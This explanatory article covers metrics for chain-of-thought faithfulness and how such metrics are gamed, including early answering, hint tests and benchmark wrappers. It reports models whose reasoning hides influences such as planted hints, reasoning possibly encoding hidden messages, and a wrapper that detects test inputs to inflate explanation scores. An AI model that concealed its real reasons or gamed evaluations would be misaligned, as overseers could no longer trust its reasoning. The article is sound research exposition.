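# Faithfulness metrics for chain-of-thought reasoning and how they can be gamed

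## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This tends to improve the answers, and it gives people reasoning they can read. If the text records how the model reached its answer, a doctor can check the grounds for a diagnosis and a safety team can look for signs of cheating. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers use faithfulness metrics to estimate this, mostly by altering, removing or isolating the text and recording what happens to the answer.

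Suppose a model is asked how many pens Maya has left after she buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. It might write "7 boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens. Taking away 15 leaves 69", and then answer 69.

The model produces this text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token it runs one computation, called a forward pass, over the prompt and everything it has written so far. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass has a fixed depth, so it cannot carry out a calculation whose number of steps grows with the problem. The written steps can be part of the calculation, because once the model has written 84, later passes can start from that number.

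But the model doesn't have to use what it wrote. The question is still in its input when it produces "69", and it may compute the answer directly from that. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The model gave its explanation after it had answered, so the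 explanation was not strictly a chain of thought.

Reasoning written before the answer can be just as loosely connected to it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. On easy questions, the probes could predict the final answer from early in the reasoning, well before it appeared in the text. On harder questions, the probes' predictions improved as the text progressed towards the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted the answer before the model had written any reasoning, and pushing the internal state along the direction the probe had found changed the model's answer. This intervention matters because being able to predict a model's answer early does not show that the model has settled on it, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions. Reasoning that justifies an already settled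 answer is called post-hoc rationalisation.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which discusses explanations of language-processing software in general, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. They worry about a judge who reads a convincing but false explanation of why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and believes it.

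Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. The two imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which outputs to trust, even though the highlights would misstate what the system had relied on.

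They leave out correctness for a similar reason, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. Suppose the model writes that 7 boxes make 74 pens, takes away 15, and answers 59 because of those steps. The reasoning is wrong but faithful. Nwadike and colleagues call the soundness of the steps validity and treat it as a separate target. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, instead requires faithful reasoning to be sound as well as causally relevant and complete, so an accurate record of a mistake would not count as faithful. The definition that leaves out soundness is more useful for debugging a model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) still uses it, and adds that researchers have to measure faithfulness through behaviour because nobody can observe the internal computation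 directly.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there is always some input on which it differs from how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks, than whether it is faithful.

### Three paths between question and answer

The prompt shapes the reasoning, which may shape the answer, but the prompt may also shape the answer directly. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) want everything that bears on the answer to pass through the written reasoning, and they regard the direct path as a shortcut. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) expresses the same distinction statistically, as direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is how the answer changes when an experimenter changes the problem and holds the reasoning fixed, and the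 indirect effect is how it changes when the reasoning changes and the problem stays the same.

Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning or directly on the prompt can vary from task to task. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, by altering its working and by altering the prompt. On sums of long numbers, the model was right 78.2% of the time with its own working, 76.8% with perfect working pasted in, and 76.4% with working in which the experimenters had swapped digits at random. Changing the working therefore made no detectable difference, but a remark in the prompt endorsing a wrong answer cut accuracy to 22.8%. On grade-school word problems, by contrast, perfect working raised accuracy from 74.2% to 100% and corrupted working cut it to 1.8%, while the misleading remark left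 it at 74.6%.

### Answer probability

Counting changed answers is coarse, since the probability of a model's original answer can fall a long way before the answer changes. Many metrics instead use the answer probability, which is the probability the model gives to its original answer under a stated condition. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so an experimenter can append "The answer is" and read off the probability of 69. For the pen problem, a model of modest ability might give the following probabilities, which are illustrative rather than measured.

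| What the model sees | Probability of "69" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full reasoning | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Question, no reasoning | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Full reasoning, no question | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, while their logarithms add. A difference in log-probability corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Deleting the reasoning here lowers the log-probability by 1.59, which means the probability falls by a factor of about five. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.002 would lower the log-probability slightly more, by 1.61, although the change is less than one percentage point. A metric built on logarithms can therefore show a large effect where hardly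 any answers change.

All three figures concern one particular chain of thought, but the model's overall chance of answering 69 is an average over every chain of thought it might have written. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a formula for this average, which in simplified form is P(a | q) = Σ P(s | q) × P(a | q, s), where q is the question, a is the answer, and the sum runs over possible chains of thought s.

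### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Reasoning is *necessary* if removing or altering it, or one of its steps, changes the answer or makes it less probable. In the table, removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.20. Reasoning is *sufficient* if it determines the answer on its own, as the 0.95 in the bottom row suggests. It is *complete* if the prompt adds no further information about the answer once the reasoning is given. Here the prompt adds little, raising the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98.

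Jia and colleagues write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. Sufficiency means that H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning, is low. Completeness means that I(P; A | C), the further reduction in uncertainty from also reading the prompt, is close to zero. Necessity is a causal claim that a transcript cannot establish. Testing it requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the reasoning, the prompt or the model.

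They call the three properties logically independent, which is almost right. The exception is that reasoning which settles the answer entirely is always complete, because it leaves no uncertainty for the prompt to remove. Complete reasoning need not settle the answer, though. If a model writes "I cannot work this out" and then picks a number at random, the question would not help anyone predict the number, so the text is complete but uninformative about the answer.

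How researchers remove the question can also affect the result. *CASE* (2026) points out that when a model answers, it draws on internal states that it formed at each word of the reasoning while it could see the question. Blocking access to the question only when the model answers keeps those states, but giving the reasoning text alone to a fresh run of the model does not, so the two methods can give different results.

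Reasoning can be sufficient but not necessary. A stronger model given the pen problem might assign a probability of 0.99 to 69 with the reasoning and 0.97 without it. The same text still determines the answer for anyone who reads it, but this model can reach the answer without it, so whether the reasoning is necessary depends on the model as well as the text.

Adding "Give your answer to the nearest ten" to the question gives an example of reasoning that is necessary but incomplete. The model writes the same two sentences, ending at 69, and answers 70. It needed those sentences to reach 70, but someone who read only the reasoning would expect 69, because the rounding instruction affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

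Written reasoning can omit facts that influenced the answer, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in a difficult medical-diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted reasoning as necessary only where the model's chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it was below 1%. Then they compared how often the model reached that diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. If the rate is 50% with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

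However, the comparison does not show how the patient's sex affected the answer. It may have influenced the answer separately from the written reasoning, as the rounding did, or it may have changed which reasoning the model wrote. Only the first is incompleteness in the sense defined above. In the second case, the text could fully determine the answer and still leave out why the model wrote that reasoning.

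### Depending on the text and reflecting the process

A popular definition of faithfulness doesn't account for that possibility. *CASE* calls a process faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through the chain of thought, meaning the answer is a function of the text alone. Much of the definition's appeal is that experimenters can test it without knowing anything about the model's internals. But the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the process that led to the answer, which is what people care about.

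It is not necessary, because the text and the answer can both come from the same earlier computation. The stronger model may work out 84 and then 69 internally, write those steps down accurately, and answer from the internal result. If the text is then changed, the answer stays at 69. The text-alone definition calls this reasoning unfaithful, even though the original text accurately described the computation. The essay gives a thought experiment in which someone asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. If you regain control just in time for the last word and say "French", you fail the test.

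An answer's dependence on the written steps is also not sufficient for faithfulness. The essay gives the example of a hidden code, where the text appears to give one reason for an answer while its phrasing encodes another that no reader can see. That is speculative, but Anthropic observed something close to it. Given a hard calculation and a hint about the result, Claude sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. An answer can depend entirely on steps like these even though they misrepresent where it came from.

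I see no good answer to this argument, and the designers of the tests largely concede it. Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short to see whether the answer changes, say that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful and that other reasoning may not be. They claim only that reasoning has fewer ways of being unfaithful when the answer depends on it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, would rename these tests because, in their view, the tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They say faithfulness also requires a match with the model's inner workings, which the tests never examine.

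### Hints, rewards and Goodhart's law

In a hint test, the experimenter plants a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor guessed 72", and looks for cases in which the answer changes to 72. The experimenter then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Barez and colleagues cite mention rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how such figures are interpreted, arguing that an unmentioned hint can still act through the reasoning.

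Training can also teach a model to rely on hints that its reasoning seldom mentions. To train a model on a reward, developers have it attempt many problems, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Only the score guides the adjustment, so training can reinforce any behaviour that raises it. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and added a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. The model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what it would get by always copying the guess. As training went on, it followed wrong guesses more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

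Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. This applies to faithfulness scores as much as to accuracy. If developers reward a model whenever deleting its reasoning makes its answer less probable, training will favour text whose deletion has that effect, whether or not the text explains the answer.

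## Cutting and corrupting the reasoning: Anthropic's 2023 tests

Most of the metrics now in use derive from four tests that Lanham and colleagues, a team mostly at Anthropic, published in 2023. All four change reasoning that a model has already written and record what happens to its answers. The early-answering test cuts the reasoning short, the adding-mistakes test puts an error in one of its sentences, the paraphrasing test rewords it, and the filler-token test replaces it with dots. The team could not independently check how the model reached its answers, so they designed each test to rule out one way reasoning can be unfaithful and did not treat a pass on any of them as proof of faithfulness.

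Anthropic's main model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had been trained to act as a helpful assistant. It wrote 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question from eight multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects from grade-school science to algebra. After each chain, the experimenters asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave each option letter.

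### Early answering

Early answering tests for post-hoc reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence, starting with an empty chain, and asked the model for an answer each time. If an early answer matches the full-chain answer, the missing sentences made no difference to it. A model that depends on its reasoning should often answer differently when part of it is missing.

Anthropic's researchers then plotted the percentage of answers that matched the original answer against the percentage of the reasoning supplied. The curve always ends at 100%, because the full chain gives the original answer. The score is the area over the curve, so a higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

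The reasoning for the pen problem has two sentences, which gives three points. Suppose a model answers 69 in 20% of attempts with neither sentence, in 70% after reading "7 boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens", and in 100% with both. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is

½ × (0.20 + 0.70)/2 + ½ × (0.70 + 1.00)/2 = 0.225 + 0.425 = 0.65,

and the area over it is 0.35. For a stronger model with matching rates of 97%, 99% and 100%, the area over the curve is about 0.01. Where chains differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculated an area for each length and averaged the areas, weighting each by the proportion of chains of that length. If 60% of the chains had two sentences and scored 0.35, and 40% had three and scored 0.45, the overall score would be 0.39.

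The score depends on both whether the answer changes and where in the chain it changes. If the model in the example always answered 69 after the opening sentence, its score would fall from 0.35 to 0.20, even though deleting the whole chain would change its answer just as often as before. A chain consisting only of "The answer is 69" would score higher than either, with an area over the curve of 0.40, because the matching rate would be 20% before that sentence and 100% after it. A bare statement of the answer can therefore outscore a real explanation, which matters once developers use such scores as training rewards.

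### Adding mistakes

For this test, a language model without the assistant training rewrote one sentence of each chain to include an error. The team estimated that at least 80% of the errors were plausible. The original model then continued the reasoning from that point and gave an answer. In the pen problem, the altered sentence might be "7 boxes of 12 pens make 74 pens". A model that relies on its written reasoning should subtract 15 and answer 59. If it still answers 69, that counts as a sign that it ignored its reasoning.

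That can misjudge the model. The model writes the remaining sentences, so it could correct the total to 84 in writing and reach 69 by steps that anyone can follow. Its score would be the same as if it had ignored the text.

Multiple-choice options can also hide the effect of an inserted mistake. In one question from the paper, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone does. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model's reasoning gave 6%. That was not an option, so the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the mistake had altered the calculation.

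The results for both tests varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Early-answering score | Adding-mistakes score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
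| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder grade-school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets.

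An answer can depend on reasoning that doesn't make it more accurate. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the early-answering score was the second highest of any task. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the score was still higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped. The scores follow the model's accuracy without reasoning much more closely than they follow the gain from reasoning. They fall or stay level as that accuracy rises, except that TruthfulQA is slightly out of order. Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model might rely most on its written reasoning in tasks it does worst at without it.

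### Paraphrasing and filler tokens

The other two tests check whether the reasoning could help the model in ways that a reader would miss. A model might, for example, encode information in its choice of words. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the opening of each chain, and the original model then continued from there. They limited the rewording to the opening because the last sentences almost always stated the answer, which a paraphrase would have preserved. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer.

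If the reasoning helps because of its ordinary meaning, rewording it should not reduce accuracy, and on almost every task it did not. A change after paraphrasing would count against faithfulness, whereas a change in the early answering and adding mistakes tests counts in favour of it. A model that ignored its reasoning completely would therefore pass the paraphrasing test, so a pass is little evidence of faithfulness unless one of the other tests has shown that the answer depends on the text.

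The filler-token test checks whether the model benefits from extra computation that it doesn't write down. Each extra token gives the model another forward pass before it answers, and it might use those passes for hidden calculations. The test replaced the reasoning with repeated groups of three dots, from none up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. If the reasoning helps only through its content, accuracy with dots should be no better than accuracy with no reasoning. An improvement would mean that the model is doing useful work that the text doesn't show.

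Rows of dots did not improve the model's accuracy, which fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike its training data. This is decent evidence that extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning for this model. It is weaker evidence about what the model does while reading ordinary words, since a model could do hidden work while reading words even if it can't while reading dots.

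### Larger models and unchanged answers

Lanham and colleagues also compared models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often each model gave the same answer with its full reasoning and with none. This is the early answering test with all the reasoning removed. They reported that this measure strongly predicted the results of the full tests.

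On seven of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six, it did so more often than any other model, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. The team concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. They also tested the models on sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, which let them control the difficulty. Similarly, larger models kept the same answer more often, and so did models of any given size on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful explanations might have to choose a less capable model.

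One reader objected that this would not help with the danger of deception. If the largest models are the most likely to deceive people, and people will use the best model they can get, then those models' reasoning has to be faithful. One of the researchers replied that people could test a model's reasoning on a task before trusting it there, and that they tend to give stronger models harder work. Even a large model may need its written steps when it is near the limit of its ability. The researcher also argued that deception might take more steps than simply doing the task, and so be more likely to appear in the text. This last argument is speculative and assumes that harder tasks always produce at least as much reliance on the reasoning.

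### The confound with accuracy

Capable models also score as unfaithful for a simple arithmetical reason. On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model was right about 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so it was wrong in one condition or the other on at most 8% of questions. On the remaining 92% or more, both answers were right and therefore the same, since each question has only one right answer. More generally, if a₀ is accuracy without reasoning and a₁ is accuracy with it, the answers must agree on at least a₀ + a₁ − 1 of the questions. On AQuA, the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, so this formula sets no minimum.

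A model that can answer unaided will therefore score as unfaithful even if its reasoning accurately describes how it reached the answer. Another of the researchers acknowledged this when discussing the results, saying that any metric that relies on the model making mistakes will work poorly on tasks with one right answer. This researcher thought the experiments found less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models but did not clearly show that faithfulness declines with size. A commentator proposed comparing models of different sizes at points in training where they performed equally well, to separate the effect of size from that of ability.

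Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of models that anyone can download: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). Their unfaithfulness score, U, is the proportion of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.

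The smallest Pythia model scored as completely unfaithful on ARC Easy because its answer to each question was the same with and without reasoning. Its accuracy was only 22.8%, about what guessing would achieve, and it strongly preferred one answer letter. This preference was especially clear on TruthfulQA, where the correct answer in the version the researchers used is always A. Without reasoning, the model scored 100% on that version and 26% after the researchers shuffled the options.

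To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time. They called the proportion of questions on which the model chose the same *letter* both times N, and divided the original score by it:

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N.

A model that always chooses A has U = 1 and N = 1, so its normalised score is 1. If an able model with no preferred letter gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 92% of four-option questions, its U is 0.92. After a random shuffle, the right answer keeps its old letter about a quarter of the time, so N is about 0.25 and the normalised score is about 3.7. The normalised score is a ratio, so it can exceed 1. It is high when a model repeats its answers much more often than its preference for certain letters would explain.

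After this correction, the smallest models no longer looked highly unfaithful. In the Pythia family, unfaithfulness had fallen and then risen with size, much as in Anthropic's models, and the correction made that V-shape much shallower. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness increased with size both before and after the correction. Anthropic's finding about large models therefore held up in another family, but 13 billion parameters had no special significance on the multiple-choice tasks. The rise had already begun by 7 billion in Llama 2 and, before the correction, at about 1 billion in Pythia. Bentham and colleagues could not check whether Anthropic's small models also favoured certain letters, because those models were not public.

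The correction also showed how closely the metric follows accuracy. The R² between accuracy and unfaithfulness, which is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.74. It was 0.862 when the researchers instead gave the options in different orders with and without reasoning. The raw unfaithfulness scores for Llama 2 on ARC Easy also follow accuracy closely. The three Llama 2 models were right 72.8%, 83.1% and 91.8% of the time with reasoning, and their unfaithfulness scores were 75.9%, 82.9% and 91.9%.

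Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate at which answers change is a poor measure of faithfulness. They suggest that more capable models may already hold in their parameters the information that the written steps would otherwise supply. This is close to Lanham and colleagues' explanation for the size trend, and it does not rule out that larger models write more post-hoc reasoning. But because the rate can be predicted so well from accuracy, it adds little information about whether the text reflects how the model got its answer.

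### Models that need fewer written steps

Developers are still making models better at answering without a chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI research showing that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability. The base model is the model before it learns to act as an assistant, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers train base models to predict text, so they already aim for lower perplexity.

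draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without written reasoning. The post also discusses reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers of the model repeatedly. Such a model can do more calculation before it writes each token, and so has less need to put intermediate results into the text. A commentary on the model's release, *astra is hard to monitor*, describes it as much better than its predecessor at doing things without any chain of thought.

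Wang and colleagues treat this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, or how well an observer can identify features of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The effect on a necessity score is more direct. In the pen problem, deleting the reasoning lowered the first model's log-probability for 69 by 1.59. The stronger model gives 69 a probability of 0.99 with the reasoning and 0.97 without it, so its log-probability falls by only 0.02. The score would drop by a factor of almost 80 even if both models wrote exactly the same sentences. A decline in necessity from one generation of models to the next may therefore show only that the questions are easier for the newer model.

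Harder questions can raise the score again, as the longer sums did in Lanham and colleagues' experiment. But evaluators would then have to keep replacing their questions as models improve, and scores from different question sets would be difficult to compare. Evaluators would also learn little about the reasoning that models write on easier tasks, where the answer no longer depends on it.

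## How scores were inflated in earlier explanation benchmarks

Before language models routinely wrote out their reasoning, researchers often explained a program's answer by highlighting words in its input. If a program classified a film review as positive, they might highlight "like" and "great". Researchers tested these explanations by deleting the highlighted words, much as Lanham and colleagues later deleted sentences of reasoning. Critics then showed how to raise scores on this test without improving the explanations, either by making the program react differently to altered text or by letting the explanation give away the answer.

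DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer. The tasks included judging film reviews (the Movies dataset) and answering yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ). Agreement with the human markings shows only that a program's highlights are plausible, so DeYoung and colleagues added two scores for faithfulness. Both use the answer probability:

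comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the highlights)

sufficiency = P(answer | highlights alone) − P(answer | full text)

Comprehensiveness tests necessity. The sufficiency formula follows *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which reversed the sign of the original so that higher is better for both scores.

In their example, a program gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The probability falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a probability of 0.8, sufficiency would be 0.1. When the two scores are added, the 0.7 cancels out:

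comprehensiveness + sufficiency = P(answer | highlights alone) − P(answer | text without the highlights) = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

Both remaining terms are probabilities, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the program gives its answer a probability of 1 given the highlights alone and 0 given the rest of the text. The sum depends only on the program's output for fragments of the review, not for the full review.

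### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues exploited the fact that a few scattered words, or a review with words removed, look very different from a complete review. They trained a second program, a detector, to distinguish complete texts, highlights alone and texts without their highlights. For the last two, it also had to identify which answer the highlights had supported, so with two possible answers there were five kinds of input.

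They then built a wrapper around the original program. If the detector reported a complete text, the wrapper returned the original program's output. If it reported highlights supporting "positive", the wrapper gave "positive" a probability of 1, and if it reported a text without those highlights, a probability of 0. The predictions and highlights for complete reviews therefore stayed the same, but the scores on the Movies dataset rose sharply.

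| How the highlights were chosen | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness with wrapper | Sum of both scores | Sum with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (weights the program gives to words internally) | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to the program's answers on altered texts) | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
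| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78, and on BoolQ it rose from 0.05 to 0.88. Most of the gain on Movies came from comprehensiveness, which had more room to improve. Without the highlighted words, the original program still gave its answer an average probability of 77.7%, and the wrapper cut this to 1.6%. With only the highlighted words, the original program already gave its answer a probability of 85.8%, so the wrapper could add little.

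Random highlights with the wrapper scored higher than any of the real methods without it. The paper reports identical figures for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, which may be a copying error. But the result also holds on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, where random highlights scored 0.47 with the wrapper and the best real method scored 0.11 without it. The wrapper lowered the program's performance on complete texts slightly more on MultiRC than on the other datasets, by up to about one point, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified complete texts as fragments.

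Hsia and colleagues answer the possible objection that nobody would build such a wrapper in good faith. They argue that a benchmark exists to encourage people to raise its scores, so doing that within the rules should bring real progress. They cite ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which lower error rates required real advances in computer vision.

A score can also lose its value when nobody sets out to exploit it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) examines the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a benchmark in which systems answer questions and select the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and selected sentences match those chosen by people. For the study, 75 crowdworkers rated ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. The ranking score had a moderate positive correlation with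 the crowdworkers' ratings among earlier submissions, but the correlation was weaker among later ones and negative for some ratings. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but ten real systems with five raters each provide only thin evidence of a trend.

### The off-distribution problem

The wrapper works because the tests use off-distribution inputs, meaning text unlike anything the model saw in training. Even without a wrapper, a model's confidence may fall after a deletion because the remaining text is unusual rather than because meaning was lost.

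Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this description understates the problem. They say that when a particular trained model's confidence changes after words are removed, the removal is clearly the cause. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and they argue that on inputs the data never covered, the model's reaction depends heavily on accidents such as the random values its parameters had before training.

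One example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, an experimenter replaces it with a placeholder. Every test then produces the same input, a lone placeholder, which never appeared in the training data. Each score subtracts the model's confidence on that input, but the model could not have learned what that confidence should be.

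The way words are removed also affects the results. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words from texts in five ways, including deleting them, replacing them with a placeholder and hiding them from the model's attention. In one comparison, accuracy was over ten points lower when they replaced the words' internal representations with zeros than when they used a placeholder.

To address this, they also trained the model on a copy of each text with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random, paired with the same correct answer, so that fragments would resemble its training data. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

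Training a model on text fragments also made good scores harder to get. Hase and colleagues generated many random sets of highlights for each text and kept whichever scored best. On BoolQ, this search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for an ordinary model but only 0.32 for a model trained on fragments. They explain that when fragments are unfamiliar, it is easier to find some combination of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Much of the ordinary model's higher score therefore came from how it happened to react to unfamiliar text.

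Training a model on fragments makes it handle them more sensibly, but this repair requires retraining, so it cannot help someone who wants to test a finished model. Hase and colleagues do not claim that it removes every influence of the random starting values. It also would not stop a deliberate wrapper, because a detector can still tell a fragment from a complete review.

An earlier fix, ROAR, removes the highlighted words from the training data and trains a new model on what remains. If the highlights mattered, the new model should perform worse. The altered inputs are familiar to this model, but it is not the model that the highlights were supposed to explain. It can also learn from *which* words are missing, so the test can be gamed in a different way.

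### Highlights that encode the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines systems made of two networks. A selector looks at the whole input and picks the parts that matter, and a predictor sees only those parts and gives the answer. One such system, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when its selector gave the predictor only a single pixel.

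A single pixel cannot show the shape of a digit, but the selector network had seen the whole image, so it could work out the digit and signal it by the position of the pixel it chose. For example, one position might stand for 3 and another for 7. The predictor network could learn this code because the two networks were trained together. Jethani and colleagues proved that this kind of training favours selecting at most one part of the input when the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many parts as there are possible answers.

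Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect explanations that encode the answer in which parts of the input they select. It uses a separate evaluator, trained on inputs with each part hidden at random half the time. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of visible parts carries no information about the answer, and the evaluator has to learn from their content. The training also makes the evaluator familiar with incomplete inputs. When given the single pixels chosen by L2X, the evaluator identified only 11.4% of the digits, little better than guessing. A system the researchers trained to avoid such encoding scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

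Using film reviews, Hsia and colleagues found two ways to get past the evaluator. They counted an explanation as encoding the answer if the method that chose the highlights used nothing about the program except its predicted answer. They counted it as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points below the program's.

One scheme counted how often each word appeared in positive and negative training reviews. Once the program had predicted "positive", the scheme highlighted the words in the review most typical of positive reviews. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the program, so the scheme escaped detection. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%.

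After the program makes its prediction, the other scheme queries the evaluator to find any single word in the review that leads it to the same answer, then highlights that word. With access to the evaluator, this matches the program's accuracy exactly. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator on the same public data and combined their predictions by vote. With 100 words highlighted this way, the real evaluator was right 91.0% of the time.

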